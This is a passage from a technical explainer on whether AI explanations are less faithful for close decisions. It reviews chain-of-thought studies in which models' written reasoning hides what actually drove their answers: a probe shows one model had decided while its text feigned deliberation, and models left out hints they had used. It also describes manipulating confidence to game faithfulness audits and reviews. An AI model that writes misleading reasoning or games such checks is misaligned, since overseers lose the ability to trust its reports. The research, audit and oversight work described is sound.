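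Even so, the formula makes the result likely. Averaged over the responses a model could give, $D_1$ is the information that the extra steps provide about the answer once the supporting steps are known. It can't exceed the entropy that the answer still has at that point, so there is little for $D_1$ to measure when the supporting steps already settle the answer. For a single response with two possible answers, a small shift $\Delta$ in log-odds gives

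$$D_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2,$$

which contains the same multiplier, $p(1-p)$, that distorts comprehensiveness. The same shift counts about 25 times as much at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99.

Dividing by $D_1 + D_2$ doesn't remove the problem. In this invented example, the supporting steps add 3 to the log-odds of each answer and the other steps add 1, so the model depends on the other steps equally in both cases.

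| | Sure answer | Unsure answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the question alone | 0.881 | 0.029 |
| With the supporting steps | 0.993 | 0.378 |
| With all the steps | 0.998 | 0.622 |
| $D_1$ | 0.0018 | 0.122 |
| $D_2$ | 0.100 | 0.688 |
| Unfaithfulness | 1.7% | 15.1% |

The unsure answer looks almost nine times as unfaithful.

One result suggests that the formula isn't the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also correlated each intermediate step's unfaithfulness with its entropy. The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and often became negative, reaching −0.54 for two of the models on the document questions. If the formula always produced a positive correlation, these steps should have shown one too. This is only partial reassurance, because the compression is strongest when the output is nearly certain, as a short final answer often is, and intermediate steps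 are passages of prose with many possible wordings. It would help to compare the scores with those from removing the same number of steps at random.

### Less confident languages

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models depended more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. They gave four small open models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, for which far less training text exists. They then edited the reasoning in four ways and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell.

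On questions that mainly require knowledge, such as those about medicine or world religions, editing the written reasoning affected answers more in languages with less text. Replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite noticeably changed the probability of 4 percent of answers in English and 35 percent in Yoruba. On questions that mainly require reasoning, such as algebra and logic, most kinds of edit did not show this trend.

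Their explanation is that a model can ignore its reasoning if it can recall the answer, but otherwise has to use it. If a model has learned in English which religion a festival belongs to, a mistake in its reasoning may not affect its answer. In Yoruba, it may have only its reasoning to rely on. An algebra problem has to be worked out in either language, so the amount of training text in each language should matter less.

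Resck and colleagues then tested how much of each trend disappeared when they controlled for confidence. The table uses the strongest trend for each type of question. A negative number means the trend became slightly stronger.

| Measure of confidence | Knowledge questions, one word changed | Reasoning questions, text cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 87% | −13% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 70% | −15% |
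| Entropy of the answer | −15% | 14% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens in the answer | −7% | 13% |
| Entropy of the reasoning | 5% | 19% |

The probability of the answer therefore accounts for most of the trend on knowledge questions, while nothing accounts for more than a fifth of the trend on reasoning questions. The trend on reasoning questions is also in the opposite direction, with cutting the text short mattering less in languages with fewer resources. These percentages are imprecise because there are only eight languages, and confidence and the amount of training text rise together across them. Confidence also can't explain why the two types of question differ, because it rose with the amount of training text at nearly the same rate for both.

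The gap between the two most likely tokens, the nearest measure here to a margin, explains none of the trend on knowledge questions. So even where models depend more on their reasoning when confidence is low, they may not do so when the decision is close.

Answers depended more on the written reasoning in languages where average confidence was lower, but within a language, dependence was unrelated to confidence. On knowledge questions with one word changed, the correlation between a language's average confidence and its average dependence on the reasoning was −0.97. Among answers in the same language, it was −0.01. In English, for example, unsure answers were no more dependent on the reasoning than sure ones. The correlation among answers is the relevant one for a developer deciding which of a model's explanations to trust, because the developer is comparing answers.

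One possible reason for the difference is that Resck and colleagues measured confidence after the model had reasoned. The median probability of the chosen answer was 1.00 to two decimal places, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Measuring confidence at that point could also make an answer the model recalled look as certain as one it worked out. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead used entropy to estimate how strongly a model favored an answer before reasoning, and did find a link across individual questions, with the model tending to overlook its written reasoning when it was already confident.

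### Easier and harder questions

Jia and Mu took only the questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after the mistake and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the mistake led to a wrong answer, with the model's original accuracy in brackets.

| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (academic subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) |
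|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For each model, mistakes in its written reasoning changed its answers more often on the datasets where it was less accurate. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. Mistakes changed Gemma's answers 7.5 percent of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7 percent in global facts. DeepSeek's answers changed less often than its accuracy would suggest, probably because its training encouraged it to check its work.

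The study measures difficulty as one model's accuracy on a whole subject, so it can't show whether an unsure answer depends on its reasoning more than a sure answer in the same subject. The results from different languages are a reason not to assume that it does. Unless someone examines the text, the test also can't distinguish a model that ignored the mistake from one that noticed and corrected it, even though the second model is using its reasoning properly. On harder questions, a model may just be worse at noticing mistakes.

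In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) left the reasoning unedited and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They compared the probes with a second language model given only the text so far. If a probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model has effectively reached a conclusion that its written reasoning does not yet show.

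For DeepSeek-R1, the two predictions' rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and by 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer a probability above 90 percent from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

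Boppana and colleagues also sorted responses by confidence within MMLU, so theirs is one of the few studies that compare individual answers. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking appeared in 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 percent of the steps in the rest. When the model wrote as if it had doubts, it was more likely to be unsure internally. By this measure, the misleading reasoning is mostly in the confident responses.

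The evidence from medicine is weaker. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Deletions changed the answer more often on harder questions (a rank correlation of 0.41) and on questions where the model's answers varied more between runs (0.47).

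Only 23 of the questions were in the hardest group. Counting changed answers also inflates the scores of unsure models. A model that gives its usual answer in seven runs out of ten will give a different one in three reruns out of ten, even with nothing deleted. The least accurate model, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in 73 percent of runs on average, and deletions changed its answers 28 percent of the time. Chance could therefore account for nearly all of its score if Bolla and colleagues sampled its answers in the same way in both tests. Chance can't account for the score of MedGemma, which was 96 percent consistent but changed its answers after 23 percent of deletions. A control that deleted random details from the same questions would have separated chance changes from those caused by the original deletions.

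Reasoning on hard questions looks less faithful in hint tests. In the Anthropic study, models mentioned the hints they used less often on the harder of two benchmarks. This is consistent with the editing tests, because a model can depend heavily on its written reasoning and still leave out the hint that shaped it. But hints also change the reasoning being tested. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that 58 percent of a small model's ordinary responses contained at least one step that durably changed where the response was heading, compared with 15 percent when the question included a hint. A hint gives the model an answer in advance, much as already knowing the answer would, so rates of unfaithfulness from hint tests may be weak evidence about questions on which the model starts out undecided.

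### The same reasons for opposite answers

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) comes nearest to testing close decisions. It asked eight models factual questions and showed them documents containing false answers. One version of the prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document might be wrong. On obscure facts, the same model sometimes followed the document under one version and rejected it under the other.

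The two pieces of reasoning were almost as similar when the answers were opposite as when they were the same, with average similarities of 0.784 and 0.817 on a scale where 1 means identical. For example, when asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that he was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and also taught guitar. It accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only one of those times.

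There were only 71 such pairs, and as few as 3 for one model. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer, and that result comes from 12 pairs. The similarity comparison also excluded phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may have been the part of the text that most accurately reported why the model chose its answer.

The models' ratings of their own confidence were slightly more informative. On obscure facts, models that gave lower ratings were more likely to follow the document, but the ratings explained only about 2 percent of the variation in whether a model had known the fact beforehand.

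Similar reasoning for opposite answers can be faithful, especially when the decision is close. In the invented loan model, applicant B passes by 0.5 in log-odds. If the lender raised the threshold by 0.6, it would refuse B, and the same five contributions would correctly explain the refusal, though they would leave out the change in the threshold. Similarly, the facts about Seki may be an accurate list of what the model considered, but they don't show why it accepted the document once and rejected it the next time.

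## Whether close decisions are the ones that most need oversight

A bank or hospital might want to judge explanation methods on close decisions, even if these are no harder to explain than clear ones, because its staff may most need those decisions explained. But closeness is based on the model's score and doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, which also affects the need for an explanation.

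| | A mistake costs little | A mistake costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Close decision | An applicant barely qualifies for a store card with a $300 limit | A patient with chest pain scores just below the cutoff for immediate care |
| Clear decision | A customer with a spotless record gets the same card | A triage model confidently sends a stroke patient to the waiting room |

A test on close decisions would include the applicant who barely qualifies for a store card and leave out the stroke patient.

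### What a reviewer can gain near the threshold

When the stakes are equal, there is a good reason to review close decisions first. Suppose a lender gains $1,000 if a borrower repays and loses $9,000 if the borrower defaults. Approving someone with a repayment probability of $p$ is then worth $1{,}000p - 9{,}000(1-p)$ on average. This is zero at $p = 0.9$, so the lender sets its threshold there. If a reviewer could find out for certain whether each applicant would repay, the average gain from reviewing one application would be

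$$V(p) = \begin{cases} 9{,}000\,(1-p) & \text{if the model approves } (p > 0.9) \\ 1{,}000\,p & \text{if the model refuses } (p < 0.9) \end{cases}$$

because the reviewer would prevent defaults among the approved applicants and find good borrowers among the refused ones.

| Applicant | Probability of repayment | Model's decision | Gain from perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.989 | Approve | $99 |
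| On the threshold | 0.900 | Either | $900 |
| Applicant B | 0.622 | Refuse | $622 |
| A clear refusal | 0.100 | Refuse | $100 |

Review helps most at the threshold, but only if the reviewer can find out something the model doesn't know or has better judgment. A lender does equally well on average by approving or refusing an applicant on the threshold, so a reviewer with neither advantage would add nothing.

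Stakes can easily matter more than closeness. If A wanted a loan ten times as large, with gains and losses to match, reviewing that application would be worth $990, more than reviewing the ordinary loan on the threshold. The formula also includes only the lender's gains and losses. It leaves out the harm to the applicant, who might lose a house because of a wrong refusal that costs the lender $1,000 in profit.

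Close decisions are also more sensitive to errors in the data. At a threshold of 0.5, removing income's contribution reverses B's approval but not A's, so a wrong income figure on the form matters more for B. A faithful explanation would help the reviewer decide which entries to check.

### Mistakes that the model makes confidently

In the earlier example of a well-calibrated model, the bank should expect 40 mistakes among its 100 close decisions and 27 among its 900 clear ones. A reviewer would read an average of 2.5 files for every mistake in the close group and about 33 for every mistake in the clear group. Sending only close decisions to reviewers is therefore an efficient way to find mistakes, but they would never see 27 of the 67 mistakes, or about 40 percent. If the average mistake on a clear decision costs more than about one and a half times as much as the average mistake on a close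 one, the 27 unreviewed mistakes cost more in total than the 40 on close decisions.

This example assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an article on when people delegate to AI, notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated and that many of their confident predictions are wrong. If the bank's clear decisions were right 94 percent of the time instead of 97, they would contain 54 mistakes, more than the close decisions do.

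### Referring close loan applications to a person

US lending rules cover lenders that refer close cases to a person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes official comments on the rule that requires lenders to explain refusals. One of them, in *Comment for 1002.9*, describes a lender that scores each application and has a person assess any in a "gray band", where the score alone neither approves nor refuses. The lender decides how wide the band is, and the comment doesn't specify what share of applications should fall inside it.

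The reasons that the lender must give depend on how it reached the refusal.

| How the lender reached the refusal | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low | The factors in the scoring system |
| The score was high enough, but a person refused | The factors that the person reviewed |
| The score was in the gray band, and a person refused | Both |

A lender depends less on the model's explanation when the decision is close. If an application in the gray band is refused, some of the reasons come from the person who assessed it. When the score clearly calls for refusal, the model supplies all the reasons, and the lender may send the notice without anyone having looked at the case. An unfaithful explanation is therefore less likely to be noticed when the refusal is clear.

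### Reasons for every refusal

US lenders must give reasons for clear refusals as well as close ones. Under the CFPB's comments, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of the rule that bars lenders from simply telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score.

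The threshold can still affect which reasons an applicant receives. The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing them, both based on the factors where the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods produce different main reasons.

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average just above the passing score | Average of all applicants |
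|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |

The applicant falls furthest short on debt (20 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on payment history (30 points) when compared with everyone. The lender may use either comparison for all its refusals, even when the applicant, like this one, is 45 points below the average of those who barely passed.

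In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not remove the duties, which come from the regulation.

The EU's AI Act doesn't single out close decisions either. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the US comments, the article doesn't expressly require an accurate account of the factors the model used.

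*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a strong reason to care about clear refusals. If a credit file wrongly includes a bankruptcy, the false entry may make the model confident in refusing the loan. The applicant can correct the entry only if the explanation identifies it. It may not, since SHAP gave two different sets of reasons for one confident loan refusal described earlier.

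*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. A hospital could meet these requirements partly by sending close cases to a doctor, but the article doesn't require that. Its most specific rule is that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance, before anyone acts on it. This applies however high the system's confidence score is, though EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

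The two articles have different start dates. A July 2026 EU regulation amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, includes credit decisions among the uses postponed to 2027 and medical devices among the products postponed to 2028.

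The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the original date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendment didn't postpone it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may be hard to use. It covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a lender keep using an existing credit model without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

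### Whether explanations help when the model is unsure

Even if close decisions deserve the most review, explaining them helps a reviewer only if it leads to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this with census data in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, saw what the model predicted, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, and others saw a chart of Shapley values.

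The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent. The model was right on 75 percent of these cases, compared with 84 percent on an ordinary test set, which had a larger share of confident predictions.

Participants who saw the model's confidence adopted its answer more often when that confidence was above 80 percent. Those who saw Shapley values adopted the answer about equally often at every confidence level, as did participants who saw neither. The explanations therefore didn't help people tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

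Neither kind of information made the final answers significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model did poorly on the same cases. In the main experiment, participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own. They were less accurate than the model even in its lowest confidence band, so their review of close decisions added little.

The result for explanations is weak evidence because only nine people saw them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Zhang and colleagues had thought explanations might warn people when a prediction was uncertain, because no feature would stand out. Applicant B shows why this may not happen. The decision on B is close, but payment history contributes +1.5 and existing debt −1.2, so an explanation would show strong reasons on both sides.

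A larger experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations had no effect on how often people relied on the model. In it, 208 people checked factual claims with help from a language model. For each claim, they could use the model's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. The table shows how often each group used the verdict.

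| | Explanation of certainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model more certain | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Model less certain | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Model right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Model wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

People in all three groups relied on the model less when it was unsure or wrong. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. They also rated the explanations as less useful in those cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.65 when the model was less certain and 5.22 when it was more certain.

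Everyone in this experiment could open the documents the model had used. In the group without explanations, 83 percent opened all of them, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups with explanations. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without changing how often people accepted the verdict. A reviewer with no evidence to check might depend on an explanation much more.

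The experiment used only eight claims, so the effect of certainty may partly reflect which claims happened to be in each group. Warren and colleagues also edited some of the explanations to make them consistent and did not test whether any were faithful. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a more faithful explanation would have helped.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 49.8 percent accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent accurate after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose. The study was small (about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics), but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations increased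 those people's confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Some designs have worked better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice when the AI was wrong. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people made better decisions about when to rely on an AI if explanations showed where and why it might fail. Such explanations seem well suited to close decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes systems that explain the alternative answers when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and only the top answer when confidence is high. For applicant B, such a system would show the case for refusal as well as for approval. It would not warn a doctor about the stroke patient, because the triage model was confident.

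### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

An explanation method with a better faithfulness score on close decisions won't necessarily be more useful to the people who review those decisions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared faithfulness scores with usefulness for six attribution methods, in experiments with 1,150 participants. People studied images with the model's predictions and heat maps of the regions that supposedly mattered. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without heat maps. The usefulness score was their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations, combined over three rounds of training.

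One model told huskies from wolves by looking at the background. For this model, the best explanation method, Grad-CAM, had a usefulness score of 1.34. By the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's answers correctly 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for those who had trained without explanations. On a difficult leaf classification task, the best score was 1.13. In a third task, another model had to tell apart two kinds of fox and got half of its answers wrong. None of the six methods helped people on that task, and the best score was 1.00.

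Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how quickly the model's score fell. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks were among the most faithful by this measure.

Part of the problem may be the measure, since removal tests can give misleading scores for the reasons discussed earlier. The comparison also covered only six methods and three tasks. But even a perfectly faithful heat map could have failed on the foxes, because it might correctly show that the model relied on the ears without showing whether their shape, color or size mattered. Colin and colleagues found that heat maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes.

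Faithfulness still matters, because a useful explanation of the wrong features would mislead people. Colin and colleagues included a control group that saw heat maps unrelated to the model, and they conclude from its results that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores only partly support this, because the control's usefulness was 0.95 on the huskies and 0.94 on the foxes, but 1.02 on the leaves.

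The fox task used cases chosen by whether the model was right, not by its confidence, so the results don't show whether explanations are less useful for close decisions than for clear ones. A lender that wants to improve its gray-band reviews with explanations would have to test whether its own reviewers make better decisions when they see them.

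## How to measure and report faithfulness by margin

A lender can test whether its explanations are less faithful for close decisions by scoring equal numbers of explanations at several distances from the threshold. The statistics are ordinary survey sampling. The harder part is committing, before anyone sees the scores, to the choices that could change the result.

### The procedure

1. Fix the operating threshold, and calibrate the model's probabilities on data that the test won't use. A later change to either would move inputs from one band to another.

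2. Choose the margin bands, the faithfulness score and the number of features to remove, and record them before scoring anything. The number of features alone can reverse a result. When Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of GPT-2's answers on German texts, gradients had a higher win rate than attention if they kept the top 10 percent of tokens (54.5 to 47.2 percent) but a much lower one if they kept the top 50 percent (42.0 to 66.6). A team can prove that it chose first by publishing a hash of its plan and inputs, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) fixes its 1,280 test prompts in this way.

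3. Run the model on a large sample of the real workload, record the margins, and draw the same number of inputs at random from each band. Finding close decisions this way costs little, because it takes one run of the model per input. Scoring an explanation against 50 random selections takes more than 50.

4. Score each explanation against random selections of the same number of features from the same input, since raw scores can depend on margin even when explanations are exact. A win rate is convenient because chance is 0.5 in every band. Repeat the test with a second way of removing features, in case the first one affects close decisions differently.

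5. Plot the mean score against margin, with a 95 percent interval for each band and a line at 0.5. Without the intervals, readers may take noise for a trend.

6. Report confident errors and costly cases separately, whatever band they fall in. They are usually too rare to affect a band's mean.

7. Weight the bands by their shares of the workload, and print that average beside the curve for readers who want to know how the explanations do overall.

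Papers should also report the attribution method's settings with the results. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They argue that an attribution means little unless readers know choices such as the reference input and how the method represents an absent feature.

### How many inputs to test in each band

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out before a test whether it is large enough to detect the difference of interest. To compare the means of two bands of equal size, the number of inputs per band is about

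$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.24, the figure for exact Shapley values in the census test by Shaikhina and colleagues. The last column is the size of the random sample that would contain enough close decisions, on average, if 5 percent of decisions are close.

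| Difference to detect | Inputs per band | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | 360 | 7,200 |
| 0.02 | 2,300 | 45,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 180,000 |

Sampling by band therefore lets a lender test 180 explanations instead of 1,800. The reduction is smaller if the lender would have scored the whole random sample anyway, because a large group of clear decisions partly makes up for a small group of close ones. A random sample of about 950, including 48 close decisions, would then be enough to detect a difference of 0.10.

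The true difference may be much smaller than 0.10. Brom and Li found that a gap of 4 in log-odds corresponded to a difference of only 0.016 to 0.04 in faithfulness. At a standard deviation of 0.24, detecting a difference of 0.04 would take about 570 inputs per band, and detecting 0.016 would take about 3,500. Their scores averaged above 0.93 and probably varied less than that, so fewer inputs would be needed. But a study that finds no difference with 90 inputs per band has not ruled out a difference this small.

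The standard deviation depends on the score used, so it should come from a small pilot. Win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, which raises the sample size needed to detect a difference of 0.10 from 90 to about 130.

Related inputs also raise the standard error. When Miller accounted for the shared passages in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. A test would then need nine times as many inputs for the same precision. The same problem could arise if a bank tested several applications from one person, or several altered copies of one text.

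Comparing two explanation methods within a band needs fewer inputs than comparing two bands, because both methods can explain the same inputs and the analysis can use the difference between their scores on each input. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 45 inputs are enough to detect a difference of 0.10. A comparison between bands can't pair scores this way, since no input is in both bands.

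Comparing more bands makes chance differences more likely. Four bands make six pairs, and if explanations were equally faithful in all four, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would still find at least one significant difference about 20 percent of the time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analyzing language-model tests, reports that a third of the gaps between neighboring entries on one public leaderboard were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A lender can avoid the correction by naming one comparison in advance, such as the closest band against the clearest. Testing all six pairs with a strict correction would take about 140 inputs per band instead of 90.

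### Recovering the average

Testing equal numbers of decisions from each margin band gives close decisions far more weight than they have in practice, so the unweighted mean of the test results is not the average faithfulness across the workload. For example, a lender might make 100,000 decisions a year and test 100 from each of four bands.

| Margin (log-odds) | Decisions in the year | Tested | Mean win rate | Weight of each tested decision |
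|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.62 | 50 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 15,000 | 100 | 0.70 | 150 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 30,000 | 100 | 0.78 | 300 |
| Over 3 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 500 |

The plain mean of the 400 scores is 0.725. To recover the workload average, the lender divides each score by the probability that the test would include that decision:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{F_i}{\pi_i}.$$

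Here $N$ is the number of decisions in the year, $F_i$ is the score of tested decision $i$, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. In the closest band, that chance is 100 in 5,000, or 0.02, so each tested decision counts 50 times. The result is the same as weighting the band means by their shares:

$$0.05(0.62) + 0.15(0.70) + 0.30(0.78) + 0.50(0.80) = 0.77.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.24 in every band, the margin of error is 0.047 for each band and 0.028 for the weighted average. A simple random sample of 400 would estimate the average slightly better, to within 0.024. But it would contain only about 20 of the closest decisions, so it would estimate their mean only to within about 0.11.

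Anyone with a different mix of cases can reuse the curve. If the closest band grew to 15 percent of the workload and the clearest shrank to 40 percent, the average would fall to 0.752.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, studied the same kind of sampling for measuring a model's accuracy. They grouped images by the estimated chance that the model was right and sampled each group in proportion to its size. On some datasets this was as precise as a random sample ten times larger, and on others it made no difference. A lender who wanted only the average would do better with proportional sampling than with equal numbers from each group.

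They also tried taking more inputs from groups whose results they expected to vary more. In theory this gives the most precise average, but in practice it was sometimes less precise than simple random sampling, because their estimates of the variation were wrong. On one set of photographs, they took too few images from the group where the model was most confident, and the results in that group varied considerably. A lender should therefore set a minimum sample size for the clearest band, even if the explanations in that band look uniformly good in a pilot.

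### Finding confident errors and costly cases

Finding enough confident errors can take more data than the rest of the test. In the earlier example of a calibrated model, 27 of 900 clear decisions were wrong, so finding 90 errors would take about 3,000 clear decisions with known outcomes. A lender learns the outcomes of the loans it approves, but usually doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The confident errors it finds will therefore be mainly defaults. It may have to look for wrong refusals among successful appeals and corrected credit files, which are not a random sample of all wrong refusals.

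Costly cases are easier to identify, provided the lender sets the cutoff beforehand. If only 200 loans in a year exceed it, the lender can test them all and report their mean faithfulness with no sampling error for that year.

### Miscalibration and bands chosen late

Miscalibration can put decisions in the wrong bands. Suppose the threshold is a probability of 0.5 and a developer doubles all of a model's log-odds. No decision changes, but applicant B's margin goes from 0.5 to 1.0, and a band from 0 to 0.5 now holds only the decisions that used to have margins below 0.25. Overconfidence inflates margins in the same way. Calibrating the model before the test corrects this. A second curve with bands defined by rank, such as the closest 5 percent of decisions, is a useful check because doubling the log-odds doesn't change the order of the margins.

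Calibration doesn't fix the bias from choosing bands after seeing the scores. Suppose explanations are equally faithful at every margin and a developer tests ten bands of 100 inputs each. The highest of the ten means will be about 0.04 above the true value on average, by chance. Ten overlapping definitions of "close" would produce a smaller bias, because they share many inputs.

Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores avoids cutoffs. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) favor explicit models of this general kind for AI benchmarks, partly because these models also estimate how difficult each test item is. The analyst still has to choose the shape of the curve beforehand, and a straight line could miss a drop in faithfulness that occurs only at very small margins.

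### Moving cases between bands

A developer could also improve the curve by changing the model's confidence instead of its explanations. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that a model's owner can lower its confidence for a chosen group with almost no effect on accuracy. They were concerned that a lender could avoid openly refusing certain applicants by labeling them "uncertain" and sending them through a burdensome review.

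Their method trains the model normally on everyone else. For the chosen group, it trains the model towards nearly equal probabilities that still favor the correct answer. With two possible answers, the target probability for the correct one is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2},$$

which is 0.60 at the setting they used for credit data ($\varepsilon = 0.2$). At a threshold of 0.5, that is a margin of 0.41, so the affected applicants become close decisions. The group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2 percent of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7 percent before the change and 91.8 percent after it.

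The same technique could raise a faithfulness score, though Rabanser and colleagues did not study explanations. If a bank has 100 close decisions with a mean score of 0.40, and its developer moves 100 clear decisions that score 0.90 into the close band, the band's mean rises to 0.65 even though none of the explanations has improved. This assumes that the extra training leaves the explanations of the moved decisions as faithful as before, which nobody has tested.

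Comparing confidence with accuracy can expose the change. The model was still right about 94 percent of the time on the affected loan applicants, although its confidence was only around 60 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 in the confidence range the researchers targeted, but only 0.03 when averaged over all ranges, so a lender should publish the gap for each range. A large gap isn't proof of manipulation, because models are often miscalibrated for innocent reasons.

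The check also requires test data that include the affected group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the auditor's data, the manipulation became harder to detect. An auditor who uses only the developer's test set may miss it.

They also built a cryptographic protocol that lets an auditor confirm the calibration figures without seeing the model's internals. It took 0.42 seconds per input for the credit model and 333 seconds for a model that estimates age from photographs. Checking 1,800 inputs would take about 13 minutes for the credit model and about a week for the photograph model.

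Publishing each band's share of the workload after every model update takes much less effort. If the closest band doubled in size while the applicants stayed the same, an auditor would know to examine that band.

### Reporting the worst inputs

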